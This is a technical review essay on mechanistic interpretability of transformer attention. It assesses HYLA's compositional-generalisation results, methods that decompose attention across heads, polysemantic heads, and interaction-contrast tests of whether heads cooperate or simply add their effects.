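HYLA did better than softmax attention on both tasks. Its lead on the Raven task was 12.6 points, almost six times the standard error of the difference. Its lead on fuzzy logic was larger, at 17.9 points, but only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with three runs per model. Raven scoring also magnifies differences, because getting one of the four numbers wrong makes the whole answer wrong. If errors in the four numbers were independent, HYLA's accuracy of 69.1% and softmax attention's 56.6% would mean getting about 91% and 87% of the individual numbers right.

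The nonlinearity mattered only on the Raven task. Without it, HYLA's accuracy fell to 56.5%, the same as softmax attention. On fuzzy logic, HYLA scored 84.5 without the nonlinearity, no worse than with it. Schug and colleagues had suggested that HYLA did well on fuzzy logic because a more expressive value network can represent the nonlinear terms more efficiently. HYLA without RMSHead or the nonlinearity still scored 79.4 on fuzzy logic, compared with 59.9 for linear attention, so these results don't support their claim that the advantage requires both.

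That version keeps only one change, which is to use the code twice. One can still call this a more powerful hypernetwork, because the weights it generates now depend on products of the code's entries. Any gain on fuzzy logic may come from the terms in which one head writes what another has read. It doesn't come from a nonlinear value network, since the value network here is linear, as in ordinary attention.

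The Raven results fit the researchers' explanation better. When they made the values in linear attention nonlinear without using the code to mix the output matrices, accuracy was only 55.4%. The added nonlinearity therefore helps when the code sets the weights on both sides of it, but is not enough on its own.

The version of HYLA with a softmax keeps the normalisation that standard transformers use, but its Raven accuracy was 38.2%, compared with 56.6% for standard softmax attention. This result is harder to reconcile with the claim that ordinary attention benefits from this mechanism. The low accuracy might be a side effect of using the code twice. Softmax weights are at most 1 and often much smaller, so if every head gives a position a weight of 0.1, the layer scales its contribution by 0.01. The problem would then be badly scaled outputs rather than the hypernetwork. Either way, HYLA's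 advantage on the Raven task depends on a normalisation that ordinary transformers don't have.

### Is it more than extra computing power?

HYLA might generalise better only because each layer can compute more. In a comparison that bears on this, Schug and colleagues added another layer to the value network, with weights that also depend on the code. This raised fuzzy-logic performance to 87.7, although the difference from standard HYLA is within the margin of error. Accuracy on the Raven task was 66.6%, slightly lower than standard HYLA's. The researchers count the strong results as support for their hypothesis, but the deeper network also has more parameters, so these results can't distinguish the effect of a better hypernetwork from that of greater capacity.

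The other comparison adds capacity outside attention. In a mixture of experts, several small feed-forward networks replace the usual one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This could also let a model combine specialised operations. It barely helped softmax attention, which remained far behind HYLA on both tasks. But linear attention with a mixture of experts reached 64.3% on the Raven task, and the standard errors are too large to tell whether HYLA is better. Schug and colleagues consider the gains moderate and similar to those from making a model wider or deeper. The comparison weakens the objection for softmax attention but doesn't rule it out.

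HYLA's lead was also greatest in small models and with fewer training problems. Since ordinary attention reached 80% with larger models and more training problems, a nonlinear value network isn't necessary for compositional generalisation on this task, but it seems to help smaller models learn it from fewer problems.

### Models with one to sixteen heads

Schug and colleagues also tried to weaken the hypernetwork. They trained models with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads on the Raven task and tested them on unseen combinations of rules. Accuracy was noticeably lower with a single head, which they called a disrupted hypernetwork.

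The ordinary grouping by head predicts the same drop. To apply the subtraction rule, a layer must keep the numbers from two earlier panels separate. Two heads can attend to one panel each and copy the numbers into different parts of the residual stream, but a single head that attends to both panels blends them. Losing independent attention would therefore hurt performance whether or not we think of the layer as a hypernetwork.

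Changing the number of heads can also change their width. Schug and colleagues define a head's width as the width of the stream divided by the number of heads, and their settings for fuzzy logic and language follow this definition. For the Raven task it would give 128/16 = 8, but they list 64, and they don't say how they set the width in the runs with fewer heads. If it stayed at 64, the single-head model had a sixteenth of the attention parameters of the 16-head model. If it grew as the number of heads fell, the parameter count could stay the same, but each head would match and copy information through a much wider channel. In both cases, the runs differ in more than the number of operations that the layer can mix.

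### Language models with 50 million parameters

Both tasks are artificial, so Schug and colleagues also trained language models with 50 million parameters, in six layers of eight heads each, on 130 billion tokens of web text. HYLA predicted text better than linear attention and came close to softmax attention. The researchers find this notable because linear attention usually has difficulty recalling specific items from the context, and HYLA doesn't use a softmax either. They suggest the hypernetwork mechanism might be relevant to understanding large transformers.

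The evidence for that is weak. Success at predicting web text depends on many abilities, and this experiment didn't measure compositional generalisation separately. Unlike the experiments in the table above, it also didn't test HYLA's changes one at a time, so RMSHead or the interaction between heads could be responsible for the improvement over linear attention. Language models normally use softmax attention, which HYLA approached but did not surpass.

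### HYLA in other groups' experiments

Other researchers have also found that HYLA does well on the symbolic Raven task. *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a standard transformer, using four layers and 40 million training problems. HYLA solved 73.2% ± 0.6 of the problems with unseen combinations, and the standard transformer solved 58.1% ± 1.4. Chen and colleagues built on the original code and used the original configurations, so they repeated the result more than they independently reconstructed it.

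Their own layer reached 76.3% ± 2.1, and it comes from a different reading of attention. They treat attention weights as coefficients that combine entries from a learned dictionary. Instead of applying a softmax, they move every score towards zero by a fixed amount $\xi$, and scores smaller than that become exactly zero:

$$\text{new score} = \text{sign}(s)\,\max(|s|-\xi,\,0)$$

This removes weak connections between positions. The layer then takes a learned mixture of the weights from earlier parts of the problem and adds it to the weights for the part it has to complete, which transfers the pattern directly.

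Chen and colleagues' layer keeps the usual sum over heads and, unlike HYLA, keeps the value network linear, yet it performs at least as well on this task. Its method of transferring weights suits problems whose last part repeats the structure of the earlier ones, which may explain some of its accuracy. Still, two layers based on different interpretations of attention both improve on the standard one, so good performance on this task can't establish which interpretation describes ordinary attention.

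Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization*, used transformers with eight experts in each feed-forward layer and varied the difficulty of the task by changing the number of rules per problem. With two rules, HYLA did no better than softmax attention and sometimes did worse. On harder problems it did significantly better, and activating more experts helped much more with HYLA than with softmax attention. The researchers suggest that HYLA encourages experts to specialise in particular rules.

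We would expect this pattern if HYLA helps models recombine operations, because problems with more rules require more recombination. But a layer that can simply compute more could also help most on hard problems. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues repeated the original study's analysis of latent codes, the part that examined the internals of ordinary attention without changing it.

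### Pretrained language models

Schug and colleagues trained all their models from scratch to control which combinations the models had seen. They name this as a limitation and leave open whether large models pretrained on varied data develop a similarly structured latent code. Training on only eight rules plausibly encourages a model to organise its attention around them. Ordinary text has no such short list of operations, so researchers would first have to decide what to try to predict from the codes.

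*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts the queries, keys and values of one head as a linear combination of those of a few other heads. The models are LLaMA-3.1, Falcon-3 and OLMo-2, all pretrained and with 7 to 10 billion parameters. The predictions improve steadily as more heads are included in the combination, so heads in these models carry much overlapping information. This doesn't show how the latent codes are organised, because a code consists of attention weights, which depend on products of queries and keys followed by a softmax. Two heads can therefore have closely related queries and still attend to different tokens.

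## Do trained language models spread one computation over several heads?

Heads in pretrained models carry overlapping information, which could have several explanations. Several heads might do the same thing, so that the model can lose one without much harm. They might attend to the same tokens but copy different information from them. Or a behaviour might exist only in their combined output, so that no head can be interpreted on its own, as in the toy models of attention head superposition. Removing one head at a time can't easily distinguish these cases, because this method treats each head as a separate unit. Researchers have therefore broken trained models into other units and then checked how these correspond to the heads.

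### Splitting the weights instead of the heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire and its collaborators, decomposes the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which the researchers call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent reads a single direction, $v_c$, from its input $x$ and writes $u_c$ multiplied by $v_c \cdot x$, which measures how much of that direction the input contains. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns.

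Many different sums give the same matrix. The researchers look for one in which the model needs only a few subcomponents for any given token. During training, they remove the others, wholly or in part, in the combinations that change the model's output most, and penalise that change. This step gives adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) its name.

A layer's query matrix contains the query weights of all its heads, stacked on top of each other. The vector $u_c$ therefore has a separate part $u_c^h$ for each head, while all heads share the reading direction $v_c$. The same is true of the key matrix. If its subcomponents are $\tilde u_k \tilde v_k^{\top}$, the attention score in head $h$ is

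$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{c,k} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^h \cdot \tilde u_k^h\big)\,(\tilde v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term combines what a query subcomponent reads at position $i$ with what a key subcomponent reads at position $j$. The middle factor differs between heads, so one pair of subcomponents can raise attention strongly in one head, weakly in another and not at all in a third. This factor also depends on the distance between the two tokens, because this model encodes position by rotating queries and keys.

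The attention layer that the researchers studied most closely used 15 query and 48 key subcomponents. Most had some weight in every head, but the researchers call this only weak evidence of distributed computation, because it doesn't show what the weights do. They then studied particular pairs of subcomponents.

### Previous tokens and the word "it"

Head 1 in this layer is a previous-token head, which gives about 60% of its attention to the token before the current one. Several other heads also attend to that token, though less strongly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traces this pattern to the largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent. Both are necessary on more than 96% of tokens, and together they raise the attention scores of nearby tokens in several heads.

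When the researchers removed this query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on that attention. They conclude that the pair computes previous-token behaviour across heads.

The experiment shows that the heads rely on the same reading direction. It is less clear that they carry out a single computation. Suppose two heads each have a query of one number, and both read the first coordinate of the stream. With one row for each head, we can decompose the query matrix in two ways:

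$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The first version has one subcomponent that covers both heads, while the second has a separate subcomponent for each head. Both versions are exact, but a penalty on the number of active subcomponents favours the first, and removing its one subcomponent disables both heads at once. We would therefore expect the same ablation result if training had given several heads similar mechanisms that happen to read the same direction.

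The OV circuits give some evidence that the heads are more than duplicates. The researchers took all the heads in the layer that take part in the behaviour and measured how much the subspaces they read from overlap, and how much the subspaces they write to overlap. Both overlaps were about what random matrices would give, or slightly less for reading and slightly more for writing. Duplicates should overlap much more. The heads seem to copy largely different information from the same recent tokens, perhaps because one head's value vector is too short to carry all of it. The researchers say the effects are very weak.

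The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent that responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and newlines. Almost every head in the layer shows this interaction, but one head can attend to punctuation far back in the text, while others do so only when it is close. The model might use this to keep track of open brackets or lists, though the researchers didn't trace how later layers use it.

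A third behaviour is much more local. One query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It interacts with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there", so that the verb attends back to the first word of phrases such as "it is unusual" or "there is a problem". The interaction is strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5 and essentially absent from the other heads. Sometimes a verb mistakenly attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

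This case shows that VPD doesn't automatically spread every behaviour over a whole layer. If the previous-token mechanism had been confined to two heads, VPD could have represented it that way. Even here, the value subcomponents active along with this interaction are not confined to particular heads, so the information may reach the residual stream through more than one head.

### Features that several heads carry

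Anthropic's interpretability team worked from the model's activations instead of its weights. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained substitutes for single attention layers, called multitoken transcoders, on an 18-layer transformer. Each transcoder describes what a layer moves with 100,000 features. A feature is active on only a few tokens and writes in one direction. The transcoder's output at position $i$ is

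$$\text{out}_i \approx \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h m_f^h A_{ij}^h\Big)\, a_f(x_j)$$

where $a_f(x_j)$ is the activity of feature $f$ at the source token and $d_f$ is the direction it writes. The attention patterns $A^h$ come from the original model. The transcoder learns the numbers $m_f^h$, which together form the feature's head loading vector and say how much of each head's pattern it uses.

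A feature with a loading of 1 on one head and 0 on the others has that head's attention pattern, but a feature with loadings on several heads can have a pattern that no single head has. Some features, for example, had positive weight on the current token and negative weight on the previous one, which a single head's attention weights can't produce. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what these features are for. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and many of these features had nearly identical loadings.

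Jermyn and colleagues tested whether features spread across heads by training a second version that allowed each feature only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, because they more often moved information between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers describe this as a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, in an informal report they compare to remarks at a lab meeting.

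Part of the gap could come from duplicate heads. Suppose two induction heads attend to the same token and each writes half of the signal that promotes the next word. The unrestricted transcoder needs one feature, with a loading of 0.5 on each head. The single-head version needs two features to produce the same output, even though each head is easy to understand alone.

Duplication doesn't explain why the single-head features looked less coherent. Real features may spread across heads, so that a single head's pattern captures them poorly. Individual heads may also have several unrelated behaviours. A feature tied to such a head changes whenever the head attends for other reasons, while a combination of heads can cancel the unwanted attention. The comparison supports the view that single heads are poor units of description, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

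In a similar experiment, Jermyn and colleagues compared heads in different layers using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained one on the value vectors of the heads in layer 4, one on those in layer 10 and one on both together. The joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the other two combined to reach the same error. They take this as significant evidence that representations extend across layers. However, they chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, and two layers that copy similar information would also give this result.

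### Thousands of narrow heads

Multitoken transcoders inherit the original attention patterns. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), that computes its own. It replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Only the 64 most active heads contribute at any position. Groups of 64 heads share a QK circuit, so each layer has 96 different attention patterns. The researchers also built a version for Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,000 heads per layer.

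Many of the new heads are narrow versions of known ones. One performs induction only for "you", and another only for last names. In the Llama model, several heads handle the numbers in additions such as "36+62=". Three heads in one layer move information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits from 4 to 6, and one to final digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so the heads identify the number only in combination.

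He et al. then traced each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M to the original heads it came from. They projected its output onto the original heads' outputs and counted how many were needed to account for more than 90% of it. About half of the Lorsa heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The paper's main text gives the share that spans several heads as about 25%, which contradicts these figures from its appendix and matches only the share that came from three or more.

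The projection shows which heads' outputs add up to the new head's output, but not whether one of those heads would have been enough alone. So even the higher figure doesn't show that half of the layer's computations need several heads. For example, the "you" head came in almost equal parts from heads 5.0 and 5.7 (layer 5, heads 0 and 7), but both are induction heads, which looks like duplication.

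Lorsa is also only an approximation. In a comparison of ways to choose the QK circuits, it left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when it learned its own attention patterns, and 12.4% when it kept the original QK circuits. A Lorsa head that combines two original heads may therefore reflect a real computation or a convenient way to fit their sum. In early attempts, He and colleagues found no Lorsa heads that compose through queries or keys, even though ordinary heads do this in the induction circuit.

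### Which heads carry one step of an answer?

A different approach leaves the heads intact and breaks up the vectors that they read. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, as a sum of features. With $v_f$ for the direction of feature $f$ and $a_f(x_i)$ for its activity at position $i$, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

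$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{f,g} a_f(x_i)\,\big(v_f^{\top} W_{QK}^h\, v_g\big)\,a_g(x_j) \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

QK attribution splits an attention score into contributions from features with descriptions such as "name of an aunt or uncle", whereas ACC++ splits the same score by the singular directions of the QK circuit.

The researchers also measured how much each head contributes when a feature at one token influences a feature at another. For source feature $s$ at position $j$ and target feature $t$ at position $i$, the contribution of head $h$ is

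$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^h\, v_s\big)\, A_{ij}^h$$

They call these numbers head loadings too, but the numbers depend on the prompt, whereas a feature's head loadings in a multitoken transcoder are fixed after training.

One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". A small set of heads carries the name to the end of the prompt. Their scores combine a general preference for names with a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles. The heads with high loadings make up roughly 3–10% of those in the model. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads read at "Sally" made the model predict generic aunt names instead.

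This experiment involved more heads than normally perform the computation. When the researchers held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suggest that when the patterns are not fixed, later heads start to attend when earlier ones stop, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. If a behaviour survives the loss of one head, several heads may therefore produce it together, or a substitute may become active only after the loss.

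In another case, two groups of heads with opposite roles help the model answer "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues call the first group concordance heads. In these heads, the match between "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score, and the mismatch between "red" and "banana" lowers it. In the second group, discordance heads, these effects are reversed. Concordance heads write features for plausible properties, discordance heads write features for discordant statements, and later layers turn these features into an answer.

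The researchers changed the colour that these heads read from yellow to red, without changing the prompt. The concordance heads stopped attending to "banana", the discordance heads started, and the answer changed to "No". The scaled output of one such head was enough to flip the answer, and several heads together had a stronger effect. This is clear evidence that several heads contribute to one judgement. Kamath and colleagues suggest that different concordance heads might check different aspects of a statement, but they didn't test this.

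QK attribution explains a head's attention scores but not its attention weights. The weight on one token also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and the method doesn't automatically find which of those scores matter. The sparse autoencoders leave an error term, which in some prompts hides where a feature came from.

### Several operations in one head

A single head can also do more than one thing, which affects how we should read all the results above. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying heads on ordinary text instead of on prompts for one task. The heads it examines in Claude 3.5 Haiku include some that earlier research had described in terms of a single task.

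One of these is an early head that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning when the tokenizer has split the word, and from "776" to "1" in 1776, because the tokenizer splits years too. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the three behaviours are distinct, because the head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for them. The head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, although the tokenizer splits all years up to 1999. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed this limit.

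A second head selects the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. In other contexts it attended to whatever the model had marked as relevant, such as the label in a sentiment task, and copied it. Its queries and keys formed one continuous cloud. The researchers' best guess is that answering multiple-choice questions is one instance of a single, general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced.

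A third head attends from a country to a city that doesn't belong to it. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, though one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. This rule was hard to see in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The odd pattern came from key composition, which can't be seen from the tokens alone.

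A head writes into many dimensions, so it can use different directions for different behaviours. A head with several behaviours, like the line-width head, can therefore be polysemantic without superposition, since it doesn't need other heads to keep those behaviours apart. Luger and colleagues contrast this with a neuron, which writes in only one direction. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, later components need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them.

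Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for such directions with singular value decomposition, which ACC++ uses to split QK circuits. They also applied it to OV circuits and feed-forward layers. Each term of an OV circuit reads one direction and writes another with strength $\sigma_k$. The reading directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the writing directions. The researchers gave each direction a number $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it stays in the model. For the OV circuits and feed-forward layers, the rest comes from a run on an altered prompt, so that later layers still receive realistic inputs. They trained these numbers to keep the model's predictions close to the original and to make as many of the numbers as possible zero.

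Only a small share of the directions in the name movers mattered on the indirect-object task. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a name mover combines several overlapping subfunctions that separate along these directions. On a gendered-pronoun task, scaling particular directions was enough to switch the model's prediction between "he" and "she".

These experiments show that a task uses only part of a head, but they are weaker evidence that each direction is a separate function. Singular directions are perpendicular by construction, and two real operations in a head needn't be. The directions also aren't unique if two of the $\sigma_k$ are equal. For instance, if a head copies two coordinates equally strongly, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane of those coordinates gives a valid decomposition. The three clusters in the line-width head are more convincing evidence of separate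 functions, because they correspond to behaviours recognisable in ordinary text.

### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) claims that grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values, concentrates circuits into far fewer heads. The study compares three Pythia models, which have standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which have grouped-query attention. In each model, Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The table gives the number of heads removed. The counts for factual recall use only facts that all three models in a family knew.

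| Model | Query heads per key-value head | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | over 20 (couldn't do the task) | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen models fail after fewer removals on every task, but a removal doesn't mean the same thing in both families. It disables one head in Pythia, while in Qwen it disables a set of keys and values and therefore all six or seven query heads that use them. The indirect-object task fails after two to five query heads are disabled in Pythia and six or seven in Qwen, so by this count Qwen needs more. For induction, the removals in the three Qwen models could cover up to 14, 36 and 42 query heads, compared with 22 and 28 in the two Pythia models that can do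 the task. Only factual recall still shows a large difference between the families when counted this way.

Even that difference may not reflect a concentrated circuit for facts. In the two larger Qwen models, removing the same set of keys and values in the first layer had the greatest effect on both the indirect-object task and factual recall. Removing this set may damage the model's processing of text in general. As a control, Venkatesh removed heads in other layers, which did no harm and sometimes improved performance. This control doesn't test whether removing part of the first layer causes general damage. A better one would measure how well the damaged model predicts unrelated text.

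The counts also depend on the choice of facts. Pythia-6.9B required 93 removals with the shared facts but only 4 with all the facts it could recall. The paper also gives two different counts for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, one removal in its table and eight in its text. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that only matched models could isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. The comparison therefore doesn't show that grouped-query models spread their computations over fewer heads.

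### When a decomposition merges heads or splits behaviours

VPD, the multitoken transcoders and Lorsa all produce units that cross the boundaries between heads, while HeadVis and the singular-direction analysis show several operations inside one head. These results indicate that heads often aren't the natural units of what an attention layer does, but they differ on how often a computation spreads over several heads. In the Goodfire model, most query and key subcomponents have weight in every head, whereas about half of the Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M come mainly from a single original head.

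The three methods that produce cross-head units also share a possible bias. Each favours descriptions with few active units, which encourages using one unit to describe several heads that do similar things. Some of the spread they find may come from this bias. It is less of a concern for QK attribution, which never merges heads and also finds several heads carrying the same step. That result is harder to interpret, however, because some heads take over only after an intervention.

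A second bias affects how much of a layer seems to be distributed. Luger and colleagues point out that multitoken transcoders and Lorsa give each unit one output direction, so they split a broad behaviour such as induction into many units. Suppose a layer has one induction behaviour that uses 60 directions and two heads, and 20 simple behaviours that each use one direction and one head. Then 60 of the 80 units (75%) span more than one head, but only 1 of the 21 behaviours (about 5%) does. The shares that He and colleagues report could therefore be much higher or lower than the share of behaviours that span more than one head.

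VPD seems less likely to split behaviours in this way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that when the number of available subcomponents was varied by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas ordinary transcoders used nearly all the features they had. This is good evidence against unnecessary splitting, but it doesn't rule out that VPD merges similar mechanisms from different heads.

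Heads can share a computation without being in superposition, which also requires more computations than heads. Anthropic's team became more confident after its transcoder experiments that models have attention superposition, but in 2026 Luger and colleagues, from the same company, write that they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. The heads that track line width don't qualify, because each is interpretable by itself. The previous-token mechanism in the Goodfire model doesn't either, because head 1 is recognisable as a previous-token head without the others.

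## What evidence separates a cooperating circuit from heads analysed one by one and added up?

Several heads can take part in one behaviour without doing anything more together than adding to the same logits. The null hypothesis can therefore be that the effect of a group of heads equals the sum of its members' separate effects. Rejecting it requires experiments on several heads at once, but even in those experiments, effects can depart from additivity for reasons other than cooperation.

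### Factual recall as a sum over heads

Factual recall is the best case for the additive account. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They computed how much each component contributes directly to each logit. A head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could also split its contribution by source token. They found three kinds of heads:

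- Subject heads draw mainly on the tokens for "The Colosseum" and raise attributes of the building, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads draw mainly on "is in the country of" and raise many countries, without favouring the right one.
- Mixed heads draw on both and raise both kinds of answers.

Feed-forward layers, as well as attention heads, raise the scores of many countries. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has a total of 4, while "Rome" and "Spain" each have 2, so the sum selects the right answer although neither group does so alone.

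Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive when several components independently raise the logit of the correct answer, differ in which other answers they raise, and together favour the correct answer even if no single component does. Their toy example tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the logit of "true" for multiples of 2, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and the logit of "false" is fixed at 1.5. The logit of "true" is therefore 0.5 higher than that of "false" for 12, and 0.5 lower for 4 or 9.

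Some of their results support the view that heads work independently. Subject heads extract the same attributes whatever the prompt asks for, so "basketball" rises even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Patching the strongest relation heads didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests that these heads' output doesn't depend on the subject.

Direct contributions add up to the logit in every transformer, once the final normalisation is fixed. That sum includes the contribution of an induction head, even though the head would be useless without the previous-token head. Additivity therefore describes only the last step and leaves open whether the contributions are independent. Chughtai and colleagues saw signs of some dependence. The relation sometimes affects where subject heads attend, and mixed heads use information about the subject that earlier components have moved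 to the relation tokens. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Four runs of the model

A direct test of additivity needs four runs of the model: with both heads, with only head A, with only head B and with neither. If $f$ is a measure of performance, such as the logit of the correct answer, the interaction contrast is

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{only } A) - f(\text{only } B) + f(\text{neither})$$

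Three invented cases show how it behaves.

| | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | $I$ | Effect of A with B present | Effect of A with B absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each needs the other | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Backup | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

The last two columns let us read the contrast $I$ another way, as the effect of head A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent. $I$ is zero if B does not change A's effect.

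The sign is easy to get wrong when measuring damage. Joint damage below the sum of the separate damages means that the heads depend on each other. If each head needs the other, removing either one does 3 units of damage and removing both also does 3, which is less than the sum of 6. If the heads back each other up, removing either one does no damage but removing both does 3 units, so joint damage exceeds the sum. Some studies use the opposite labels. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which removed heads and feed-forward neurons from medical language models, treats joint damage below the sum as a sign of redundancy.

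The three cases also correspond, in the order of the table, to the ADDER, AND and OR logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025). The paper shows that common single-component experiments each fail to recover one kind of gate completely. Replacing a component's output in a normal run measures its effect with the others present, so it finds ADDER and AND gates but not complete OR gates. Restoring a component's normal output in a run on an altered prompt measures its effect with the others absent, so it finds ADDER and OR gates but not complete AND gates.

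Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore run both searches. Connections found only by the first belong to AND gates, those found only by the second belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. This avoids testing every combination of heads, but the two searches need comparable thresholds. If one is stricter, it can miss an ADDER connection that the other finds, making the connection look like part of an AND or OR gate.

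### Where an interaction can come from

For two heads in different layers, the contrast can isolate composition. Let $x$ be the stream before head A, $a$ what A adds to it, and $b(\cdot)$ the output of head B as a function of what it reads. Suppose no other component lies between them or after B, and the measure $f$ reads the stream in a fixed direction $w$. The four runs give

$$\begin{aligned} f(\text{both}) &= w\cdot\big(x + a + b(x+a)\big) & f(\text{only } A) &= w\cdot(x+a)\\ f(\text{only } B) &= w\cdot\big(x + b(x)\big) & f(\text{neither}) &= w\cdot x \end{aligned}$$

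Everything cancels except the change that A causes in B's output:

$$I = w\cdot\big(b(x+a) - b(x)\big)$$

If we also freeze B's attention pattern and the normalisation, $b$ is linear and the difference is $b(a)$. The contrast equals the contribution of the path from A through B, which is the virtual head described earlier. For example, suppose the stream contains 1 in the output direction, A adds 2, and B adds half of what it reads. The output is 4.5 with both heads, 3 with only A, 1.5 with only B, and 1 with neither, so $I = 4.5 - 3 - 1.5 + 1 = 1$, which is half of the 2 that A wrote.

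Freezing the attention pattern leaves out query and key composition, so $I$ would miss the connection between the two heads of the induction circuit. If the pattern is allowed to change, $I$ includes query, key and value composition. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the interaction comes from changes in the attention pattern.

Two heads in the same layer both read $x$ and write $a$ and $b$. At the layer's output, the contrast is

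$$(x+a+b) - (x+a) - (x+b) + x = 0$$

Any interaction between them must arise later, in normalisation, a feed-forward layer, a later head or the final softmax. For the neuron described earlier, which computes $\max(0, a+b-1.5)$ from two heads that each write 1, $I = 0.5$.

How much interaction arises depends on how curved the later computation is. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a formula for the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it. The same calculation works for two heads in one layer. If the later computation is smooth,

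$$I = a^{\top} \bar H\, b$$

where $\bar H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. If researchers substitute other values instead of zeros, $a$ and $b$ are the differences from those values. The interaction vanishes when the later computation is linear, and it is small when the substitution barely changes the heads' outputs.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from code, because the correct circuit is then known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of the 129 Tracr models they examined, so a method can do well on these models without being able to handle interacting heads.

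*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the interactions between all 15 pairs of six heads in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Removing two first-layer heads separately lowered the logit difference by a total of 2.244, but removing them together lowered it by only 0.732. The figures were almost the same for two heads in the next layer. Pairs from different layers were roughly independent, so the strong interactions were between heads in the same layer, which cannot compose.

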